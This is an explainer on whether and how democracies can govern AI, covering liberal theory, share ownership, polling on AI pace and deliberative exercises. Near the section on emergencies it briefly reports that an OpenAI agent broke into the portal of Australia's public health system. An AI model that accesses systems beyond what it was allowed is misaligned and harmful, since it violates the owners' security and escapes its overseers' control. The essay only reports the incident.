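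Competition adds to the pressure. Redwood Research expects that, as AI improves, organisations that refuse to defer to it on more and more decisions will fall behind competitors that defer. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is hard to maintain under these conditions. A government's work consists largely of millions of tasks such as assessing disability claims, setting bail and choosing which restaurants to inspect. A country could automate these one at a time without deciding to let AI govern. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 20 years people will no longer understand the financial and political systems they live under.

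Drift has one advantage over a referendum, which is that most of its early steps are reversible. A council can take bail decisions back from a model while it still employs people who know how to make them, but someone has to track how much has been handed over. Mowshowitz notes that Apollo Research, which studies AI risks, wants governments to require reports on how far AI labs have automated their own work. Legislatures could ask public offices for similar reports. If a benefits agency reported that its staff had overruled the model in 9% of cases one year and 0.2% three years later, either the model had improved or the staff had stopped checking, and an inspector could reopen a few hundred files to find out which.

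## The case for rights, markets and divided power

People disagree about whether voters, specialists or AI systems should govern. Some liberal writers would rather limit the powers of whoever governs, and they think a majority needs restraining as much as a king does.

### Madison on factions

James Madison, a future US president, wrote *The Federalist 10* (1787) to persuade New Yorkers to accept the proposed national constitution. He defined a faction as any group united by a passion or interest that conflicts with other people's rights or the common good. Everyone else can outvote a faction that has fewer than half the votes, but a majority faction can pass the laws it wants. Madison thought a majority would be most tempted to act unjustly when setting taxes, because it saves whatever extra it makes the minority pay.

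One cure for faction would be to give all citizens the same opinions. Madison rightly dismissed this as impracticable in 1787, but it may become less so if a few AI models advise a billion people. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) lists the flattening of people's preferences among AI's risks.

Madison preferred to limit what factions could do through elected representatives and a large country. More people means more religions, trades and interests, so a majority with a single motive for oppressing others is less likely to form. If one does form, its members will find it harder to discover one another and act together.

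In *The Federalist 51* (1788), Madison added that each branch of government needs both the means and the motive to resist the others: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." He thought a protector who did not depend on the people, such as a hereditary monarch, was a "precarious security", since the protector might side with the majority against the minority, or turn on both. Scott Alexander's Kemalist AI, which would step in when an elected government broke basic rules, would be such a protector. Madison allowed that if angels governed people, government would need no controls.

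His remedy has drawbacks when the danger comes from labs racing one another. Competing labs check one another's power, but if one holds back a product it considers harmful, another may sell it.

### A public vote on a model's values

Suppose a model's billion users vote on what it should tell someone who asks whether abortion is wrong. If 51% chose one answer, 490 million people would get a model that contradicted them on a matter of conscience. Madison argued that a large republic protects minorities, but size would do little to protect these users. In a large legislature, groups that lose on one issue can trade support on another, but a referendum on a single question produces a majority every time. Phones have also made it easy for people who agree to find one another.

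Alexis de Tocqueville, a French aristocrat who toured the United States in 1831, asked in *Democracy in America* (1835) where an American wronged by the majority could turn, since the majority chose the legislature, filled the juries and made up the militia. During the War of 1812, a mob in Baltimore attacked a newspaper that opposed the war. The militia did not answer the call to stop it, the mob killed one man, and a jury acquitted the ringleaders. Tocqueville thought social pressure went further than violence, because people who expected to be shunned for a view stopped expressing it.

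John Stuart Mill took up this worry in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that social pressure could be worse than bad laws because it reaches into private life and leaves fewer ways to escape. He wanted to protect unpopular opinions because they may be true or partly true, and because even a correct belief becomes a dead dogma if nobody challenges it. A model trained to give the majority's answer would apply that pressure in private conversations about sex, faith and politics, where people might otherwise have explored their doubts.

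The economist Friedrich Hayek objected to central decisions for a different reason. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that much of the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among people who know their own circumstances. A central board cannot collect it, because the statistics it works from leave out important local differences. Prices let people adjust to one another without anyone collecting this knowledge. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less of it, though few know why.

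Hayek's argument is a reason not to set the same rules for every AI user. A cautious answer about drug doses may protect a teenager but endanger a rural nurse's patient when the nearest doctor is six hours away. Voters can't know about most such cases. A central body could perhaps now learn more than Hayek thought possible, because an AI can talk to a billion people about their circumstances. But what people tell a chatbot still differs from what they would choose if they had to live with the consequences.

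His argument is weaker for catastrophic risk. The price of a chatbot subscription does not reflect the danger that the next model poses to people who never subscribed, so the market does not signal that danger the way a rising price of tin signals a shortage.

All three objections apply equally to the labs. A company that picks one answer about abortion for a billion people is also a central board, and it is smaller and less representative than an electorate. A public vote also might not impose the majority's moral opinions. In 2023 OpenAI paid ten teams to design ways for the public to take part in decisions about AI. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, quote a participant who advised a person unsure about continuing a pregnancy to find support from someone who would not push her towards any option. People who disagree about abortion could vote for a model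 that answers this way.

### Pluralist and homogenising democracy

In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, the blogger Andy Masley argues that people who want AI to be "democratic" often confuse two ideals. He favours pluralist democracy, which gives people with very different beliefs some control over how they are governed without letting any group force its way of life on the others. The other ideal, homogenising democracy, assumes that the good majority already shares the right values and treats everyone else as an obstacle.

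His example is a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim. If residents vote on every new building, the Muslims will probably never get a mosque. Each vote would be fair by the standard of equal influence, but the result would still violate freedom of religion.

Masley applies the distinction to data centres. About a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots daily, though opponents of data centres often say that nobody is asking for them. He thinks it would be absurd to ban a product because half the public hated it while a quarter liked it. One reader replied that plenty of voters would happily ban fast food or Apple. That is a fair description of voters, but it strengthens the case for limits on what majorities can ban.

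He also expects that putting models' values to a vote would make the models much more conservative, which few people who call for such votes want. He cites a poll in which more Americans viewed Jefferson Davis, the president of the slaveholding Confederacy, favourably than unfavourably. Google ran into a similar problem when it set up a nine-member outside ethics board. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of its DeepMind lab, recalled that the appointment of a prominent conservative set off protests and that the board collapsed within a week.

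Masley is glad that current models mostly share his own liberal views, which makes his position less pluralist than it sounds. A conservative who dislikes those models has no more say over a lab than a Muslim has over the Catholic town. His better suggestion is that communities with very different outlooks should each have their own powerful models. This would suit religion and sexual ethics, where Mill would also have left people alone. It would not work for biological weapons, because one community's permissive model could lead to deaths in all the others. Masley accepts this, and says citizens have a right to democratic control over such risks.

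### Himmelreich's objections to participation

Johannes Himmelreich goes further and doubts that governing AI requires much new public participation. He makes five objections in *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022).

- Calls for participation rest on weak grounds. People can demand a democratic justification for something that coerces them, pervades their lives or organises their cooperation. He thinks AI does none of these by itself. A court that uses COMPAS coerces people, but the court already answers to the law.
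- Participation is redundant, because legislatures, courts and agencies already govern the institutions that use AI.
- It takes time and money, which the worst-off people lack, so those with more of both would dominate.
- It is morally short-sighted and creates oversights of its own. A panel of a chatbot's users might, for example, never think of the workers who label its training data.
- It is the wrong response to the injustices that prompt the call. If a hiring program discriminates against women, a public meeting may not fix it.

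He would instead make the agencies that carry out collective decisions more democratic. Voters and their representatives would settle broad questions, such as performance standards, and leave specialists to settle detailed ones, such as which data to train on.

In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) reply that social media and search engines pervade people's lives only because of their algorithms. They also deny that existing law makes participation redundant. Legislators do not decide that companies may replace their translators with AI by requiring watermarks on AI-generated text. They report that civil servants in Dutch local government have often introduced algorithms without any policy decision by politicians.

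Wielinga and Buijsman take the objection about the burden of participation more seriously. They suggest paying participants and asking them to help govern AI systems, which takes less work than helping to design them. They also argue that being heard has value apart from its effect on the outcome, citing an experiment by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues in which an algorithm divided goods among members of a group. Explaining the algorithm did not make people think it was fairer. Letting them discuss and change the division did, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that seeing that no better division existed may have persuaded people, in which case the outcome still mattered.

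Some of Himmelreich's critics defend a more modest position than the one he attacks. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, think democratic governance is most valuable for decisions that affect society as a whole. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reject eight sceptical arguments as misconceptions but grant that democratising AI may have drawbacks. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* agrees with Himmelreich that direct participation could be costly and burdensome, and proposes indirect democratic oversight.

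Himmelreich's case for relying on existing institutions is convincing for a hospital's scheduling software but much less so for frontier models. He published in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT was released, and it is now hard to argue that AI has no pervasive effect of its own. The institutions he relies on also barely govern the American labs. But he objects to extra participation, not to elections, so most of his argument is consistent with a new law putting the labs under an agency answerable to Congress.

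### Buying a share of control

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes spreading influence over AI through share ownership. One or more companies would develop artificial general intelligence, and people, pension funds and governments all over the world would buy shares in them. The host country, probably the United States, would set safety rules and could block a dangerous product, but it would promise not to nationalise the companies or tax away their profits. Rivals such as China could invest too, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for any one country, which would give them a reason to want the project to succeed. Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo" and says he does not hold it with great conviction.

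Bostrom compares global share ownership with nationalisation using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. If a fraction s of the world's people share an asset equally and everyone else has none, the coefficient is 1 − s. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so a project that belonged equally to all of them would score about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that global share ownership scores between 0.90 and 0.92. On this measure, selling shares to the world is slightly more equal than giving the project to American voters.

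The comparison usefully shows how many people an American vote would leave out. It is less useful for judging who would have control, because Bostrom's model could include several classes of shares, with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. If founders held 1% of the shares, all in the top class, and everyone else held ordinary ones, the founders would have 91% of the votes. He offers the numbers only as an illustration, and would like votes to be widely spread. Within the United States, votes are also spread more evenly than shares. The richest 1% of Americans own 54% of publicly traded shares, but each of them has only one vote in an election. Bostrom suggests that charities and governments could buy shares for people too poor to invest, but those people would then depend on someone else's generosity for their say.

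### Deep democracy

Supporters of "deep democracy" want decisions about AI to reflect everything each person values and how strongly they value it, so that a minority's deepest concerns still shape the result. The methods they have in mind include bargaining, voting systems that account for how strongly people feel, and trade between people with roughly equal wealth.

Suppose 100 citizens must choose how to run their primary schools. Sixty mildly prefer AI tutors, and 40 strongly prefer human teachers. A compromise would use AI tutors but let any family choose a human-taught class. If the citizens cannot agree, the schools close, an outcome everyone rates 0 out of 10.

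| Policy | Score from each of the 60 | Score from each of the 40 | Bargaining score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tutors for all | 8 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Human teachers for all | 6 | 9 | 7.1 |
| AI tutors, with a choice | 7 | 8 | 7.4 |

Under majority rule, AI tutors win by 60 votes to 40 against every alternative. The mathematician John Nash proposed a different rule for bargaining, which is to multiply together each person's gain compared with having no agreement and choose the option with the highest product. The last column gives the hundredth root of that product, which ranks the policies in the same order. The compromise wins because leaving 40 people with almost nothing lowers the product.

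The answer depends heavily on what happens if talks fail. If the schools would keep their human teachers, the 40 would already have a 9 and would refuse the compromise. If failure meant a majority vote, the 60 could count on an 8 and would refuse it too. Whoever chooses the fallback can therefore decide the outcome. The 40 could still offer the 60 something else, such as paying more of the cost, but this favours minorities with money.

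People can also lie about how much they value each option. If the 60 pretended that anything short of AI tutors for all was worth only 1 to them, their policy would win. Quadratic voting discourages such exaggeration by giving everyone the same budget of credits to use across many issues. Casting n votes on one issue uses n² credits. If each of the 60 cast one vote for AI tutors and each of the 40 cast three for human teachers, the minority would win by 120 to 60, but each of its members would have used nine credits instead of one.

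Nobody has run a country this way. Supporters hope AI will make it practical by working out what millions of people want and searching for compromises among them. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* concludes that parts of AI-assisted deliberation can work in carefully designed settings, but not yet reliably. It recommends that AI support discussion rather than make decisions. A right to choose a human-taught class would produce the same compromise without any calculation, which is a good reason to rely on rights where people can live by different rules. Deep democracy would be more useful where everyone has to share one policy, such as on the pace of AI development.

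### Who enforces rights and property

Rights need someone to enforce them. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* that Georgia had no authority over Cherokee land. Georgia defied the ruling, President Andrew Jackson did little to enforce it, and within a few years the army had driven most of the Cherokee west. In 1957, when Arkansas used its National Guard to keep Black students out of a high school in Little Rock, President Eisenhower sent in the army to enforce a court order. Both presidents were elected, so democracy does not guarantee that rights will be enforced.

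Undemocratic governments can also protect property, but they can more easily withdraw that protection. Colonial Hong Kong had secure property and respected courts under governors appointed by London. In May 2021, the authorities used a national security law imposed by Beijing to freeze Jimmy Lai's controlling stake in the company that owned *Apple Daily*, a newspaper critical of the government. The paper closed the next month, and its readers could not vote out the officials responsible.

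To guard against seizure, Bostrom would like the AI companies to have treaty protection, influential investors at home, and data centres in several other countries, whose governments could seize them if the United States broke its word. These measures would make expropriation less attractive, but they all still depend on a government or a court. Foreign shareholders would be especially exposed. If Congress put a 90% tax on AI profits, American investors could at least try to vote its members out, whereas a Kenyan pension fund could only sue, lobby or sell its shares at a reduced price.

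## Whether voters can judge questions about AI

An American who wanted to vote out the members of Congress behind a tax on AI profits would have very little influence over the result. In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs argued that one vote carries too little power to justify the effort of learning enough to use it well. If he was right, most voters will know little about AI, however much it affects them.

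### What an informed vote is worth

Suppose a voter has a one in ten million chance of deciding an election, and the better candidate's victory would be worth $10,000 to her. Choosing the better candidate is then worth $10,000 divided by ten million, or a tenth of a cent, which is too little to justify a weekend of reading about AI safety tests. Economists call this rational ignorance, because even a clever and conscientious voter has better uses for her time. The odds in this example are realistic. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that in the 2008 US presidential election, a voter's chance of deciding the outcome was about one in ten million in a few closely fought states and one in 60 million on average.

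The sum changes for a voter who cares about everyone's welfare. Let p be her chance of deciding the election, B the benefit to her, N the number of other people affected and b the average benefit to each of them. If a dollar for a stranger matters to her a fraction a as much as a dollar for herself, an informed vote is worth

p(B + aNb)

If 330 million other Americans would each gain $10,000, and she gives a stranger's dollar a thousandth of the weight of her own, her vote is now worth about $330. If she cared about strangers as much as herself, it would be worth $330,000. A bigger country lowers her chance of deciding the result but raises the number of people who benefit, so the value of her vote does not shrink toward zero. Because AI affects people everywhere, she might count all eight billion of them, which would raise the $330 to about $8,000.

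But these figures are upper limits, because studying rarely turns a wrong vote into a right one. If a week of reading made her ten percentage points more likely to choose the better candidate, it would be worth a tenth as much, or $33 in the American case, which is a reason to follow the news but hardly a reason to learn how engineers test a model.

### Systematic mistakes

The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that voters' errors do not cancel out, because they lean in the same direction. If 90% of voters instead chose at random, their votes would split almost evenly and the informed 10% would decide the election. Caplan compared how about 1,500 Americans and 250 economists answered a 1996 survey. The public was more suspicious of markets and foreign trade, more pessimistic about the economy, and more likely to see any loss of jobs as a loss to the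 country. Most of the gap remained after he controlled for differences in income, job security and ideology.

Caplan's explanation extends Downs's. A mistaken vote has almost no effect on the voter who casts it, so she is free to believe whatever feels good. If enough people share the same error, Condorcet's theorem implies that a large electorate is almost sure to choose wrongly.

In the survey, the public was much more likely than the economists to blame the economy's troubles on machines displacing workers. In 1996 the evidence favored the economists, since people who lost jobs on farms and in mills had generally found others. AI that could outdo people at most work might break that pattern. Caplan treats expert opinion as the correct answer, which is reasonable only while the experts' evidence still applies.

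Voters might not need to understand policy if they could at least dismiss governments that fail. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels doubt that voters can do even this. Their best-known example, in *Democracy for Realists* (2016), is a series of shark attacks that killed four people in New Jersey within twelve days in July 1916. The resorts lost much of their summer trade. Achen and Bartels estimated that the attacks reduced President Woodrow Wilson's vote share in the state's beach counties by about three percentage points that November, although he could hardly have prevented them.

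Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall tried to confirm this in 2018 and could not. They compared fatal shark attacks throughout American history with county results in presidential elections from 1872 to 2012, and found no consistent effect. Even the New Jersey result weakened when they made different but reasonable choices about, for example, which counties to include. Achen and Bartels replied that few of the other attacks had done comparable economic damage. They may be right, but then the evidence about voters in general comes from only one election in one state.

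Research on disaster spending is more worrying for AI policy. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation, although a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. Achen and Bartels also found that voters judge presidents mostly on income growth shortly before the election. A government could therefore expect some reward for rushing out a risky AI system in time for an election-year boom, but if it prevented an AI disaster, voters would see no result to reward.

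### Polls on rules and pace

In September 2026, 86% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). About three-quarters had little or no trust in the companies' leaders.

Most also think AI is moving too fast. The polling centre AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, and 64% of them said so, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% said it was moving too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In the same poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders,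 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). President Trump's main argument against slowing down is that China would gain an advantage, so his priorities differ from the public's on this point.

Voters may find it hard to act on these views. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party would do a good job. Someone who clearly wants slower development may still not know whom to vote for.

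The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters in late September 2026 about superintelligence, which it defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought people would keep little or no control over it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, though half expected companies to build expert-level AI with minimal safeguards.

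### How far the wording matters

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is the most useful poll for testing the effect of wording. On 10 and 11 June 2026, the institute, which advocates regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters about the same policies in several ways. The respondents came from panels that people choose to join, so they may differ from voters in general.

| Question | Answers |
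|---|---|
| Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it (AI Policy Institute) | 82% agree |
| A temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, or no regulation (AI Policy Institute) | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| Companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos) | 58% oppose |
| Four options on pace, including stopping until experts can evaluate safety (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
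| Mandatory safety standards, or the same temporary ban (AI Policy Institute) | 66% standards, 21% ban |

Support for some kind of halt runs from 21% to 82% depending on the question, so campaigners on either side could accurately quote a figure that helps their case. The 82% figure is the least reliable, because people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, and all three of the institute's agree-or-disagree statements favoured human control. Researchers can guard against this by also including a statement that takes the opposite view, as *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) did on slowing AI down.

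Voters' answers to the forced choices are more consistent than they look. Support for the ban fell by 42 points when mandatory standards replaced no regulation as the alternative, because most voters prefer standards to a ban and a ban to no rules. They also preferred standards to no rules, by 78% to 8%, as that ranking implies. Support for banning a local data centre likewise fell from 57% when the alternative had no AI rules to 38% when it came with safeguards. The institute described its standards attractively, saying that they would stop people from using AI to make biological weapons. Still, people with no real opinions would be unlikely to produce such an orderly ranking. It also matches CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

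Views on who should write the rules are less clear. When asked to choose, 62% of the institute's respondents preferred government-led standards and 24% preferred company-led ones. When Gallup let people support more than one arrangement, 54% wanted government rules and 53% wanted companies to agree on rules together. A legislature could reasonably read Gallup's result as support for a mixture of the two.

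Opinion has also shifted. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 49% of respondents said in 2023 that AI was developing too fast. The rise to 64% in the AP-NORC poll may partly reflect different answer choices, because 19% said they were uncertain in 2023, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked a speed. Gallup found that Americans' attitudes to AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults.

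Achen and Bartels think most people take their opinions from their party. That pattern is not yet obvious in opinions on AI safety, since 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans in the institute's poll preferred mandatory standards to no regulation. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) also found that support for legal rules was linked mainly to whether people thought existing policy went far enough, rather than directly to ideology. But this is a correlation, and people who want more rules are likely to say the present ones are too weak. The parties may also not have taken clear enough positions for their voters to follow.

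### Where the public and experts differ

In 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions. It found most of the experts through conference programmes. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Fewer jobs were expected by 64% of the public and 39% of the experts. The two groups hardly differed on regulation, with 58% of the public and 56% of the experts worrying more that the government would do too little than that it would do too much.

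Pew's figures don't show ignorant voters demanding rules that specialists think foolish, as a supporter of guardianship might expect. They also don't settle whether the public or the experts are right about AI's benefits. The experts know more about the technology, but many of them also earn their living from it, and both groups answered before AI reached its present abilities. On the pace of development, the public may have no expert consensus to contradict. The 2,778 AI researchers whom Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed in late 2023 disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

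### Whether people want AI to decide for them

The best evidence on whether people want to hand decisions over to AI comes from the ninth round of the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues, a series of online surveys in which people also respond to one another's ideas. Of the 1,103 participants, who came from 69 countries, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. But when asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, only 3.7% chose an AI deciding for them. Another 8.4% chose a person deciding for them, and 49.7% chose an AI that helped them understand the issues while they decided. So at least 89% of those who thought AI could make better decisions than their representatives apparently did not choose to have it decide for them.

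The project also asked people to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even then, 65.8% said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence. Many agreed that humans should decide because humans are the ones affected. This view is close to Christiano's argument from equal stakes and conflicts with the idea that people want only good services from a government.

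The sample is young and online, with 67% under 35, so it can't represent the world's population. The project's earlier figures are also confusing. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* says 58% thought AI could make better decisions than local representatives, but its research director, Zarinah Agnew, gives 37% for a very similar question about government. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58% trusted chatbots more than elected representatives, which is a different question because a person can trust a chatbot more than a politician without wanting it in office.

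### Giving people time and evidence

A poll does not show why people hold their views. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a ranking of preferences looks the same whether it comes from a considered value or from social pressure. Giving people more information might help, but it can also be a way to manipulate them.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked 815 Americans about AI before and after a set of readings. Most read neutral explainers that described AI either in human terms, such as how models "think", or in mechanical terms. The choice of wording had little effect on their views. Another 97 read extracts about catastrophic risks from AI, and afterwards had a lower opinion of its effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. An hour or less of one-sided reading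 changed their views, so a change of mind is not in itself a sign of better judgment.

The political scientist James Fishkin designed the Deliberative Poll to deal with this problem. Researchers draw a random sample that resembles the population, usually several hundred people, and give them a questionnaire about their opinions. The participants read briefing materials that advisers from opposing sides have checked. They discuss the subject in small groups with a neutral moderator, agree on questions, and put them to experts who disagree with one another. Then they answer the questionnaire again in private, so that nobody has to go along with the group. A control group answers the questions without deliberating, which helps show whether outside events changed people's minds.

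Participants have much more reason to learn about the issue than the voters Downs described, because each of 500 participants contributes a five-hundredth of the result and the organisers usually pay for their time. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) uses a cheaper version, in which respondents read in the questionnaire why some experts fear uncontrollable AI and others do not.

Deliberative Polls have changed opinions and, occasionally, policy. Electricity companies in Texas held eight between 1996 and 1998. On average, the share of participants willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. The companies invested in wind power, and in 1999 the state set a target for renewable energy. Even strongly partisan views can change. At a national event in 2019, Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return to their home countries before applying to enter legally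 fell from 79% to 40%. However, the organisers choose the subject and the briefing materials, and the changes in opinion are limited to the few hundred people who take part.

### Public input into the companies' rules

Lovely likens the 2023 exercise by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project to market research. Participants used an online tool called Polis to propose rules for an AI model and vote on one another's proposals, submitting 1,127 statements and casting 38,252 votes. They heard no experts and held no discussions, so the exercise was not a Deliberative Poll. Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a list of principles, then trained one small model on that list and another on a list its own staff had written.

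The two lists overlapped by about half. The public's list put more weight on objective information and on making answers accessible to people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less bias than the model trained on the other list, in tests covering nine social categories such as race and age, and did equally well on language and mathematics. Anthropic left out statements that divided the participants, such as whether AI should put the common good ahead of individual preferences. This prevented what Masley fears, a narrow majority imposing its values on everyone else, but it also avoided the questions on which people most needed a fair way to decide. Anthropic later added one of the public's principles, on respecting disability rights, to the list it used for its Claude 3 models.

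In 2025 OpenAI went a little further, asking more than 1,000 people in several countries to judge possible responses from its models. It compared their judgments with its published rules for how the models should behave. Where the two differed, OpenAI adopted some changes and declined or postponed others. The public had some influence in both cases, but the company decided how much.

### Recent deliberations on AI

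In November 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, brought together 503 people in India and the United States to discuss AI agents, which carry out tasks for users. Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash took part. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, the guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. These questions are sensible for a product team, but they take for granted that companies will build the agents. None of the companies had to follow the participants' advice. A Meta executive quoted by Stanford CDDRL, the university centre that houses the lab, describes the benefit as products that respond to public opinion.

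The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a more political event that the lab had held the month before. In it, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado considered the proposals in Colorado's AI law, and the study included control groups. The law covers programs that help make decisions about people, such as whom to hire, rather than chatbots. Legislators had passed it in 2024 and had already postponed its start by several months, so the participants were advising on decisions that others had largely made. The legislature was also free to ignore their advice.

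Taiwan has the clearest example of a deliberation on AI that contributed to a law. By early 2024, fraudsters were running online advertisements with AI-generated videos of celebrities, including Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. In March the government texted 200,000 random phone numbers and selected about 450 people from those who volunteered, so that the group resembled the population. They met online in groups of about ten. Among other things, they wanted platforms to verify who was paying for advertisements, and to share the losses of anyone defrauded by an unverified advertisement. In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that required large platforms to check advertisers' identities.

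The government already wanted to act against these advertisements, so the participants may have strengthened its case rather than changed its plans. Many of them had also seen the fake videos themselves, an advantage that people discussing superintelligence would lack.

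## Whether democracies can act fast enough

Taiwan's legislature passed its anti-fraud law about four months after the government texted those phone numbers. That is quick for a democracy, but METR estimates that the time horizons of AI models now more than double in that time. Some people conclude that a small group will have to make the most urgent decisions about AI without waiting for a vote.

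### The case for a small group

Thomas Hobbes published the classic argument for undivided authority in *Leviathan* (1651), two years after the English Parliament's side executed the king. He thought that people without a common power over them would live in constant fear of one another, and that a divided government would return them to that condition. "Powers divided mutually destroy each other," he wrote. Hobbes accepted that an assembly could hold this authority, but he preferred a monarch, who can take advice in secret and cannot disagree with himself out of envy or self-interest. He also observed that even assemblies turn to temporary dictators when they are in great danger.

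The German jurist Carl Schmitt argued in *Political Theology* (1922) that no constitution can list every emergency in advance, so someone has to decide when the normal rules no longer apply and what to do instead. He called that person the sovereign. Schmitt joined the Nazi Party in 1933 and defended Hitler's murder of political rivals a year later, which is a warning about where his theory can lead. Still, someone has to decide whether an emergency exists, and with AI it has often been a company. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned in August 2026 that one of its agents had broken into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox.

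Scott Alexander gave the argument a new form in late 2026, in an essay called *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", the view that a careful lab should stop building dangerous AI, and its staff should quit, whatever their rivals do. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander would most like a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen, so he wants to protect a fallback he calls Plan C. Under this plan, the labs that take safety most seriously would race to widen their lead. When AI was about to become truly dangerous, they would agree to pause, use their lead to make one system safe, and release it just before less careful rivals caught up.

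If a careless lab is going to build superintelligence anyway, a careful lab that quits gives up its own lead, which is the only one anyone would have used for safety. But a legislature that needs three years to pass a law can do little with a three-month lead.

However, racing may reduce the time available to act. Suppose a careful lab would reach the dangerous level in 24 months and a careless rival in 26. By racing, the careful lab gets there in 18 months, but the rival copies its methods, spends more to keep up, and gets there in 22. The careful lab's lead has grown from two months to four, but legislatures and everyone else have four fewer months before the careless lab reaches the dangerous level.

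### Buterin's reply

In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, uses Alexander's earlier writing against him. In the 2010s Alexander had urged people to settle disputes with methods that favour whoever is right. Debate does, because true claims tend to have better evidence, while violence works equally well for anyone. Buterin argues that racing is like violence in this respect, since nationalists who want America to dominate the world through AI would follow much the same plan, and so could any lab that believed itself to be the good one. If both sides in a conflict have sound reasons to think they are right, a policy of winning first and being kind later can ruin both.

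Buterin also expects Plan C to breed mistrust among the labs that would have to pause together (EconoTimes, *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands*, 2026). There are already signs of this mistrust. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly" (Curi, Mills and Fried, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). A pause at the critical point would require each company to believe that the other had really stopped.

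Alexander answered that he favours bargaining too. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him as saying that his first choice is a pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the most careful companies, though he accepts that the companies might fail to agree on one. The narrower disagreement that remains is about what to do if bargaining fails. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes an option between racing and quitting. A lab would publicly stop research on making its models more capable, move those staff to safety work and products, and resume the research if its rivals did not follow. The lab would fall somewhat behind, but it would find out whether its rivals were willing to stop.

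Buterin's objection doesn't prove that Plan C would turn out worse than letting a careless lab win. His stronger point is that nobody outside the labs can tell which of them deserves to win, and Plan C has no role for a public body that could decide. The plan also depends heavily on one judgment, made by a few people at the last possible moment, about a system that may be impossible to recall.

### Atomic energy

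Democracies have legislated quickly on a frightening technology before. The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, and President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. The act moved control of the technology from the army to a commission of five civilians, whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. It also set up a joint committee of Congress to oversee the commission. Congress changed course within that year. The first bill, which would have left the armed forces with much more influence, stalled after scientists who had worked on the bomb campaigned against it.

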